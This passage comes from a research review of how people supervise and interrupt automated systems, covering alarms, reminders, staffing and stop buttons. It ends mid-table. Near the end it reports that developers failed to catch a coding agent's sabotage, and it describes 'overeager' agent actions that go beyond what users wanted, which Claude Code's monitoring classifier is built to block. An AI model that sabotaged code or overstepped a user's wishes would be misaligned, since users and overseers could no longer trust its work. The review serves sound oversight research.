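| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 48 judgements for each display, the difference in accuracy is just two judgements. The time saved is larger but still uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval includes no improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. Green check marks appeared beside requirements that the agent had counted as met, including some that it hadn't met, and may have reassured people when they should have looked further.

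An earlier part of the same research let people intervene while the agent was working. Twelve participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or refuse certain actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. These controls didn't help people who hadn't noticed anything was wrong, though running three tasks at once must have made errors harder to notice.

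Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed descriptions of agent failures to 73 experienced users, who tended to judge the more severe failures harder to notice. People who had experienced a particular failure thought it easier to notice than people who hadn't. This could be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people can only report failures they noticed. The participants gave opinions rather than measurements, but if they are right, a pause button will be least useful for the most severe failures.

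### When stopping costs money

A mistaken pause usually leaves a programmer idle for only a few minutes, so she can pause whenever something looks odd. A trader who supervises automated trading risks more, because prices keep moving while the software is stopped and the firm still owns whatever the software has bought.

EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function, which immediately cancels pending orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. Suppose a program has bought £10 million of shares in one company and is about to sell £10 million of shares in a similar one, so that a general fall in prices will cost the firm little. If a trader stops the program between the two trades, the firm holds the first shares without the offsetting sale, and a 2% fall in their price would cost it £200,000. Ideally, the trader would first find out which trades are complete and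 how to balance them by hand, but that takes time.

Hesitating to pause software can be far more expensive than pausing it. Over several days from 27 July 2012, the US firm Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

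The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's staff had made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which brought the old code back into use there too. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Stopping the software did not end the emergency, because Knight still had to close these positions.

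Even if a person had noticed the fault and reacted within ten seconds, about 15,000 trades would already have gone through. When software trades that fast, a firm needs automatic limits as well as a person who can pause it, just as a plant needs automatic protection against failures that become dangerous within seconds. The person can then decide what to do about the remaining positions.

### What EU law will require

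Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

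The words "safe state" matter because halting a system may not make it safe. Stopping an agent after it has copied 6,000 of 10,000 database records may be harmless if the original records are intact, but not if the agent was deleting each one as it went. A designer who takes this requirement seriously has to decide in advance what the system should finish, undo or leave alone when someone presses the stop button.

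Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new dates for several of the Act's requirements. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists human oversight among them. The EU has since adopted a postponement. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk under either set of rules, so most of the people in these studies would have no legal right to a stop button even then.

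## Which alerts help a supervisor who must both watch and act?

A stop button is useful only if the supervisor notices that she needs it, and an alert can help her notice. Alerts seem to work best when they mark the exact moment to do something she already intends to do, or show what changed while she was busy. Alarms for rare faults are harder to get right, because even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

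The warehouse operator might have all three kinds of alert. A fault alarm sounds when a load seems to sway too much. A reminder flashes when it is time to restart Robot 3. A change display marks the robots that stopped or took a new route while she was driving another one.

### Why most fault alarms are false

Suppose software judges each of the six robots once a minute, and in one judgement out of 1,000 the load really is unsafe. The alarm sounds for 99% of unsafe loads and 1% of safe ones. In an eight-hour shift, the software makes 2,880 judgements. About three involve an unsafe load, and the alarm will probably sound for all three. But it will also sound for about 29 of the safe loads, so only about 9% of the alarms are real:

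share of alarms that are real = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

If the operator takes 30 seconds to check each false alarm, she loses more than 14 minutes a shift, over twice the six minutes she spends driving robots by joystick. Each check also stops her from watching the other five robots.

| How often the load is unsafe | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
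|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000, with a stricter threshold | 94% | 0.1% | 48% |

The last row shows the same detector with a higher threshold, assuming its scores for safe and unsafe loads follow bell curves of equal width, as in the standard signal detection model. It misses 6% of unsafe loads instead of 1%, but false alarms drop from 29 a shift to about three.

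Designers usually prefer a low alert threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible and produces mostly false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts.

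The stricter alarm could still catch more unsafe loads in practice. Suppose the operator responds to every alert from the strict alarm but ignores one in ten from the sensitive alarm because so many have been false. If she finds no unsafe loads on her own, she will catch 94% of them with the strict alarm and 89% with the sensitive one.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well while it is silent. The warehouse operator should doubt the alarm when it sounds but trust it when it is silent, since only about one silent judgement in 99,000 misses an unsafe load. False alarms ought to reduce only compliance, and misses ought to reduce only reliance.

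In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that people don't neatly separate compliance from reliance. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right 60% of the time. This imperfect aid either gave many false alarms but never missed a fault, or missed most faults but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

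Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling faults from normal readings (d′ = 2.04) than students whose aid missed faults (2.61) or who had no aid (3.03). The false-alarm group also steered worse than students with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent. They had apparently kept checking the gauge during the silence, although their aid never missed a fault, so false alarms had reduced their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms.

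The students whose aid missed faults still caught 95% of the faults it missed. But a fault occurred in half of the 30-second trials, so they had good reason to keep checking. An operator who sees a real fault once a week would probably check much less.

Wickens and Colcombe found that false alarms can be preferable to misses. Student pilots did a similar steering task while watching a traffic display for conflicts. One version of the alert produced false alarms and misses equally often. Another, with a lower threshold, produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Presumably they didn't need to check the traffic display while the alert was silent.

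The two studies may disagree because their false alarm rates differed. The alarm sounded in 80% of fault-free trials in Dixon's experiment, compared with 47% of safe encounters in the second version of the study with pilots. The study with pilots also compared two separate experiments, so something else may have differed between them. Either way, a moderate number of false alarms seems tolerable if the supervisor has other work to do and the alarm rarely misses a real problem.

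People adjust to how often an alarm has been right. In a meta-analysis for the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people more often followed alerts without checking as the share of real alerts rose, and more often looked at the evidence themselves when the aid was poor. Drivers are a partial exception. In an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms did not reduce compliance.

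An alarm can also show how serious a problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Wickens and Colcombe added a middle level for doubtful cases but found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the middle level sped up pilots' responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard.

A signal that grows steadily may suit gradual problems better than a single alert. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) reports a pilot study in which 13 people supervised four simulated drones. When a drone drifted off course, people reacted faster to a wristband that buzzed more as the drift increased than to a single buzz. When a drone was going to be late, however, a single squeeze from a pressure vest worked better than a continuous one.

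### How reliable is reliable enough?

The most quoted answer is Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's 2007 estimate that an aid stops helping if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain the method in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons of people with and without an aid, from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance better, worse or no different, then fitted a line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

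Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with the size of each effect instead of a simple score. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and got this line:

benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The benefit, measured in standard deviations, reaches zero at a reliability of about 65% (4.64 ÷ 7.11). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit.

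Some results are far from the line. In one artificial search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a drone study, an aid that was right 80% of the time gave no benefit. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people worse at anything, both from the same research group and using similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

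A more basic problem is that reliability includes every time an alarm is correctly silent. The warehouse alarm is 99% reliable, although 91% of its alarms are false. An alarm with a dead battery would be 99.9% reliable, because 99.9% of loads are safe and it would be silent for all of them.

Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software's score depended on how many pairs of safely separated aircraft they included, since each pair for which it gave no alert could count as a correct response. The score was well above the 65% mark if they counted all of these responses, but below even the bottom of the confidence interval if they counted none.

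The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about aids for common events, but a poor minimum standard for alarms about rare ones. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between the share of alarms that are real and how much an aid helped, so that share is not clearly a better measure. Designers probably have to test a fault alarm with supervisors doing their usual work, at close to the real rate of faults.

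### Reminders that come at the right moment

A reminder is easier to get right than a fault alarm if the software already has a record of what the supervisor needs to do and when. Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, tested two kinds of reminder. As in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, participants controlled simulated air traffic and had to remember an unusual action, this time when accepting certain aircraft. An aid on the screen listed those aircraft and what to do with them.

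The memory aid helped when it flashed just as the aircraft that required a special action needed accepting. People then forgot the action less often, and remembering it interfered less with their other work. Aids that did not signal when the aircraft was present were no better than no aid. A permanent note saves people from having to remember what to do, but they still have to watch for the moment to do it, and the watching is what takes effort.

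*Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (2016) reports two later experiments with a similar task. They tested whether practice could replace an aid or make it work better, and whether the way the experimenters described the task mattered.

| Support | Forgotten actions | Harm to other work |
|---|---|---|
| List with no signal at the right moment (2011) | No improvement | No improvement |
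| List that flashed at the right moment (2011) | Fewer | Less |
| Practice without an aid (2016) | No improvement | No improvement |
| Aid with long practice (2016) | Some remained | Disappeared with practice |
| Aid with less practice, but without calling it a "memory" task (2016) | Few | None |

The last two rows suggest that people decide in advance how much attention a duty will need. Only those who expected a memory task kept some attention in reserve, and they stopped once they learned from experience that they could depend on the aid. A manager could apply this by telling the warehouse operator "the screen will flash when Robot 3 needs restarting" instead of "don't forget to restart Robot 3". That would be bad advice if the flash sometimes failed, because she would have stopped checking for herself whether the robot needed restarting.

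Reminders are more useful for finishing an intervention than for starting one. Software can easily record that a robot has been paused for five minutes, so it can prompt the operator to restart it at the right time. To prompt her to stop a robot, the software would have to recognise a dangerous load. The reminder would then be a fault alarm, with the same problem of false alarms.

Even an accurate alert can come too early or too late. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) had students supervise five simulated drones and steer them around hazards. One version of the software made a hazard flash as soon as a drone was heading for it. Another tracked the students' eye movements and flashed the hazard only when a student seemed unlikely to respond in time.

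With the early cue, students made more memory and planning errors, in which they looked at the problem, decided to do something else and didn't get back to it in time. With the late cue, they more often failed to see the problem in time. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert can also become a false alarm if the danger goes away by itself.

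A designer could try to avoid both kinds of error with an unobtrusive mark that appears early, stays on the screen, and starts to flash when time is running out. The early mark would let the operator plan, and the flashing would remind her if she forgot.

### Showing what changed

After three minutes with the joystick, the operator needs to know what the other robots have done meanwhile. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simple way to show such changes, using a simulation of a ship that holds its position automatically with thrusters. The 22 participants, who had no experience of such ships, watched nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position.

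Each participant did 12 scenarios of about five minutes. Halfway through some of them, they had to leave the display for about two minutes to take a demanding test of memory and attention. In some scenarios, the software put an arrow beside any reading that had risen or fallen sharply, and the arrow stayed after the reading settled. At the end, an alarm sounded and the participants had to choose quickly among six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

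| | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, not interrupted | 80% | 70% |
| Correct responses, interrupted | 58% | 78% |
| Effort, not interrupted (0 to 150) | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| Effort, interrupted (0 to 150) | 78.6 | 67.3 |

The arrows almost removed the effect of the interruption on accuracy, and they made the task feel easier for people who had been away. They did not help people who had watched throughout, though the drop from 80% to 70% could easily be due to chance (p = .23), because each person did only three scenarios in each condition.

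Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows raised the workload of uninterrupted participants, but the evidence is thin. The two ratings differ by about three points on a 150-point scale, and they report no test of that difference. Participants did say that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to look at, which is enough reason to try showing the arrows only after an absence.

The arrows did much less for speed. Interrupted participants took 26.4 seconds to choose correctly without arrows and 23.9 seconds with them, while uninterrupted participants without arrows took 14.6 seconds. The arrows closed only about a fifth of the gap, and even that gain is uncertain because it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that people returning from an interruption also have to remember what they were doing, which the arrows didn't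 help with. A reminder such as "you were about to check Robot 5" might help them remember.

Displays that explain what automation is doing have had mostly encouraging results in other research. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that supervisors with such displays tended to have better situation awareness and perform better, without a higher workload, though the results varied with the task.

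### Keeping up with several coding agents

Programmers who run several AI agents at once have the same trouble as the warehouse operator. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often did this, usually with about three agents. The developers relied on spinners, blinking dots and glances across their screens, but sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they worked on something else.

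The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which combines reminders with a change display. Each agent has a card on a dashboard. The card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. A short summary shows what the agent has changed and decided. ParallelPilot's planning tool warns the developer before work starts if two tasks would change the same file.

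Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Each project had six tasks.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

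The developers worked 63% faster and found it easier to keep track of the agents. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. Long and colleagues tested the planning tool, the summaries and the dashboard together, so the alerts may account for only part of the improvement. For example, avoiding two conflicting tasks saves a developer time even without an alert.

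The experiment measured how well people kept agents busy, not how well they caught mistakes. The developers did not have to review the code, and an alert that an agent is waiting is much easier to get right than an alert that its work is wrong. Long and colleagues cite another experiment, with over 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the warnings.

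### When to interrupt

The researcher Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways for a computer to time an interruption. Each would suit a different message to the warehouse operator:

| Method | How it works | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The alert demands attention at once | A load is about to fall |
| Negotiated | The alert announces itself, and the person decides when to deal with it | Robot 2 needs a new route in the next ten minutes |
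| Mediated | Software chooses a moment when the person seems free | Robot 4 has finished its orders |
| Scheduled | Messages arrive at fixed times | Battery levels, every half hour |

McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment published in 2002. People generally did well when they could negotiate interruptions, but they sometimes dealt with them late. When they had to respond immediately, they were prompt but made more mistakes.

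An emergency therefore calls for an immediate alert, since a late response may be useless. But immediate alerts also do the most harm when they are false. If the sensitive warehouse alarm used them, it would interrupt the operator about 32 times a shift, and 29 of those interruptions would be false alarms. A designer could reserve immediate alerts for faults that will become dangerous before the operator would next look, and let her choose when to respond to the rest.

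Negotiated alerts suit most routine notices because the operator can finish a round of checks first, and a mark that stays on the screen lowers the risk that she forgets. Mediated alerts could in principle do better, but the software has to estimate how busy she is. Gartenberg's late cue was a version of a mediated alert, and its delay left some people too little time to notice. Scheduled messages are easy to plan around but safe only for information that can wait until the next one.

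None of the four methods works well if a second emergency starts while the operator is dealing with the first. If Robot 5's load begins to sway while she is steering Robot 3 past a visitor, an immediate alert could make her hit the visitor, and a delayed one could let the load fall. It would be better for the software to pause Robot 5 automatically and display a flashing mark for her to check when she has finished.

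## How should watching and intervening be divided?

One person can reasonably both watch and intervene when interventions are short and rare. When interventions fill much of each hour and a second fault can't wait, someone else should take over one of the two jobs. Having two people watch the same thing helps less than expected, because each tends to leave some of the watching to the other. Software can do some of the watching and stopping, but people still have to deal with what it misses and restart what it stops.

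### How much goes unwatched

Suppose the warehouse grows to ten robots, and each now needs an intervention every two hours. That makes five interventions an hour. Each takes the operator four minutes, and she then needs another minute to catch up with the other robots. If the interventions never overlap, she spends 25 minutes of every hour not watching.

Some faults that start in those 25 minutes can wait until she is back. Suppose she has to notice a new fault within two minutes. If it starts in the last two minutes of a five-minute episode, she returns in time. If it starts in the first three, she is too late. Five episodes contain 15 such minutes an hour, so she will miss 25% of faults that start at random times. In general,

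share noticed too late = interventions per hour × (minutes per episode − minutes allowed) ÷ 60

| Arrangement | Minutes per episode | Unwatched minutes per hour | Faults noticed too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, four minutes to act | 5 | 25 | 25% |
| One person, two minutes to act | 3 | 15 | 8% |
| One person, one minute to act | 2 | 10 | None |
| Two people with five robots each | 5 | 12.5 for each person | 12.5% |
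| One person watches, the other acts | 5 | None | None |

Halving the time it takes to act cuts late faults by two-thirds, which is more than adding a second person to take half the robots does. Faster controls may therefore be a better first investment than extra staff. If there is a second person, one can do all the watching while the other acts, so no faults are missed because the watcher is busy acting. But the person who acts will be busy for 20 minutes of each hour, so about a third of new faults will have to wait even after being noticed.

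The calculation assumes that the operator sees nothing else while she acts and misses nothing while she watches, but neither is quite true. The NASA operators in the Orion simulation kept glancing at their flight display while they dealt with faults, and people who only watch also miss things. If faults came in clusters, the results would be worse than the table suggests.

In the original warehouse, the operator took over a robot only twice in an eight-hour shift, for three minutes each time. If each fault left her a minute to recover, she would notice fewer than 1% of randomly timed faults too late. It would be hard to justify hiring someone to drive the robots for her just to catch those faults sooner.

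### How many systems can one person handle?

Engineers who plan fleets of drones have a simple formula for the largest number of vehicles one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain it and then correct it. The original version is

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

One formula estimates how many vehicles an operator can handle by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding 1. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. The 1 is for the vehicle the operator is dealing with now. Each warehouse robot runs for 115 minutes and then needs five minutes of the operator's time, so the formula gives 115 ÷ 5 + 1 = 24 robots.

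With 24 robots she would never have a free minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time, which she would reach with about 16 robots. The formula also assumes that she turns to each robot the moment it needs her. In practice a vehicle can wait for three reasons:

- The operator is working on that vehicle but hasn't yet found and sent a solution. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time.
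- The operator is busy with another vehicle, so this one has to queue.
- The operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness.

They add the last two to the formula:

capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits an average of five minutes before the operator turns to it, the limit falls from 24 to about 12 (115 ÷ 10 + 1 = 12.5).

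Cummings and Mitchell used data from their MIT drone experiment to see how much waiting matters. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The cut was smallest under management by exception, in which the computer fired unless the operator objected. Even then, operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed their attention.

Loss of awareness accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones. If that is right, help with carrying out interventions would not have removed most of the delay, because most of it occurred before the operator noticed that a drone needed attention. But the researchers inferred loss of awareness from any time when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, which could include time spent thinking. With only 12 participants, the percentages are also rough.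 Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

A larger study suggests that adding vehicles to a fleet can increase losses even while it increases output. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 64 people directed two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. People collected more objects with six vehicles than with four, but they also left more vehicles inside. Going from six to eight made no reliable difference to either number. People collected more objects when software helped them both find objects and assign vehicles, but this help did not reliably reduce the losses.

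Crandall and colleagues also think that average neglect and interaction times leave out too much, such as which vehicle a person chooses to help next. They built a simulation from recordings of what operators and vehicles did. To predict the effect of a new tool, they shortened the relevant interactions in the recordings and ran the simulation again. A warehouse could use its own logs this way to compare staffing plans before trying any of them on people.

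### Five ways to divide the work

The main options differ in what someone has to learn or remember when control changes hands:

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Cost of the handover | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person does both | The person who acts already knows the situation | None between people, but she has to catch up afterwards | A second fault starts while she is busy |
| A watcher and a separate responder | Someone keeps watching during an intervention | The responder has to learn what has happened | Faults arrive faster than the responder can deal with them |
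| Two watchers | Each may catch what the other misses | Small, but they have to agree who will act | Each relies on the other to check |
| Automatic safe stop, then human review | The system stops within seconds | The reviewer has to reconstruct events and restart the system | The software misses the fault or stops in a bad place |
| Reallocation when load rises | Help comes when the operator needs it | She has to keep track of which tasks are hers | She acts on a task she no longer has, or neglects one she has just got back |

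Many workplaces combine these approaches. In airline crews, for example, one pilot flies while the other monitors, but either can take the controls. Remote intensive-care nurses hand over their stable patients when one patient needs all their attention.

### Responders who don't watch

Robotaxi companies have separated watching from intervening more completely than most. Waymo's cars drive themselves and request help from a person when the software is uncertain. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants respond to these requests but don't watch any vehicle continuously, and the car's software determines whether to follow their advice. A specialist team handles harder jobs, such as dealing with the emergency services after a collision.

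One person could hardly watch 43 cars at once, so the ratio is possible only because the software does the watching. This spares the assistants long periods of waiting for something to go wrong, but it also means they can't help with a problem the car hasn't detected unless someone else reports it.

An assistant who joins partway through an event may also misjudge it. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report doesn't establish why the assistant was wrong. All seven companies in the senator's inquiry described a car's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard, but it didn't prevent this mistake. None would disclose how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders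 can't calculate the assistants' workload.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how such a system can run out of responders. It affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

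A staffing plan based on average demand would not have prevented this. Suppose ten responders each need one minute per request, and 1,000 cars each ask once every five hours. That is about three requests a minute, which ten people can easily handle. If a power cut makes 200 of the cars ask within the same five minutes, the responders can answer only 50 in that time, and the other 150 have to wait. The last car will wait about 15 minutes even if no more requests arrive.

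Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so a responder might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. The capacity formula treats every vehicle as independent, which is wrong in this case and would be just as wrong in a warehouse where one paused robot can block an aisle.

Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. This shortens the queue without adding staff, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had added as a precaution.

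### Do two watchers see more than one?

Engineers often make machines more reliable by adding a spare part. If two independent sensors each fail one time in ten, both will fail together only one time in 100. People who know about each other aren't independent in this way.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and checked an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings and compare them with it. They could do this up to 144 times in about 48 minutes. Some worked alone, and others shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation, whom they couldn't see or talk to. The partners knew that a check by either would count for both.

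| | Full checks, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked significantly less than people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into an individual one. One explanation is that people work only as hard as they think will make a difference. If a partner has probably checked a chamber already, another check seems to add little. The gap widened over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

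Together, the pairs made 13 more checks than people working alone. The difference was not significant (p = .18), but the study was small, so the second person may still have helped. If each partner had kept up the solo rate of 78% and chosen what to check independently, the pairs would have covered about 95% of the diagnoses, or 137. That would have been 25 more than people working alone, so loafing seems to have prevented about half of the possible gain.

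The automation never failed in this experiment, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they missed faults. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the pairs did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. A similar earlier study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

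A manager who wants two watchers should record what each of them checks and tell them it is being recorded. The manager could instead assign each watcher different robots. That makes it obvious who missed a fault, but it means neither watcher can catch the other's mistakes.

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. The same could easily happen when a person reviews an AI agent's work after another program has approved it.

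### Stopping first and asking later

An automatic stop removes the need for a person to react in time, provided that the software detects the danger and stopping is safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote specialists advise a truck when it needs human judgement. If nobody responds, the truck is designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A late response then delays the truck but shouldn't cause a crash.

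In the ten-robot warehouse, the operator would no longer have to notice a swaying load within two minutes if such a stop were in place. She could finish with one robot before reviewing the next. But she would still have to intervene five times an hour, and any false alarms would add to that number. She also would not have seen what led to each stop, so she might need longer than before to decide whether the robot could safely continue.

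A stop that is safe for one machine may not be safe for everything around it. A robotaxi that waits at a junction is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can hold up an ambulance. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

### Who decides when to hand over a task?

A system can also give the operator less to do when she is busy and more when she isn't. Briefly returning a task to manual control has helped people detect failures later, but someone has to decide when to make the switch.

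*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a report for NASA, compared people's decisions about when to hand over a task with a computer's. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high and click on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges either when the student asked or when the student's performance slipped.

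| Who made the switch | Screen updates with gauges automated | High gauge readings reset | Accidental key presses while the gauges were automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student, in both directions | 19 | 86% | 1.4% of updates |
| The computer took the gauges, the student took them back | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
| The computer, in both directions | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

An accidental key press is a mode error in which the student tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. These errors were rare when students made every switch themselves, presumably because they remembered what they had just done. The opposite mistake could do more harm, because the supervisor thinks the computer is still handling a task that it has returned to her.

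The last two rows combine two rules the computer used for switching, and the choice of rule also mattered. When the computer considered all three tasks instead of only the reservoirs, the share of high readings reset was 95% with one-way switching and 93% with two-way switching. Montgomery attributes the gains mainly to greater use of automation. Relieving students of the gauges did not help them control the reservoirs, which was supposed to be their main job.

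Students who decided for themselves scored the most points, but the scoring encouraged them to keep control of the gauges, because they earned points for resetting a gauge by hand and none when the computer did it. When Montgomery adjusted the scores to credit automated resets, their lead disappeared.

In a second experiment, with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student pressed the key. Two-way switching no longer produced more mode errors than one-way switching. This suggests a supervisor should confirm a handover herself when there is time. But the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments, and students who had to press the key also reset fewer high readings than those whose gauges the computer took over automatically (90% against 95%). Each session lasted less than ten minutes, too short to test whether returning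 a task keeps people alert.

Reallocation looks more promising in simulations. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Frame, Boydstun and Lopez, 2019) describes software designed for the US Air Force that moves four surveillance tasks between a person and a machine, based on how well each is doing and the person's heart rate. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average score was 50% when the person did everything and 66% with the software.

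Most of that gain follows from the simulation's assumptions. If the abilities of the person and the machine are both random numbers between 0 and 100, each averages 50, but the better of the two averages about 67. The simulation therefore shows that the software usually found the better performer, but it doesn't show that a real person would benefit. Simulated people also don't get confused when their tasks change. Frame and colleagues recognised that real people might, and added a rule to discourage rapid switching.

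### Letting software approve an agent's actions

Anthropic has moved much of the watching in Claude Code from programmers to software. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, Claude Code doesn't ask users to approve every action, and a classifier, another AI model, approves or blocks the riskier ones.

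The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without the classifier's approval. For most other actions, a quick check flags possible danger, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decisions. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. The user has become a responder who steps in when the software can't settle the matter.

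Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
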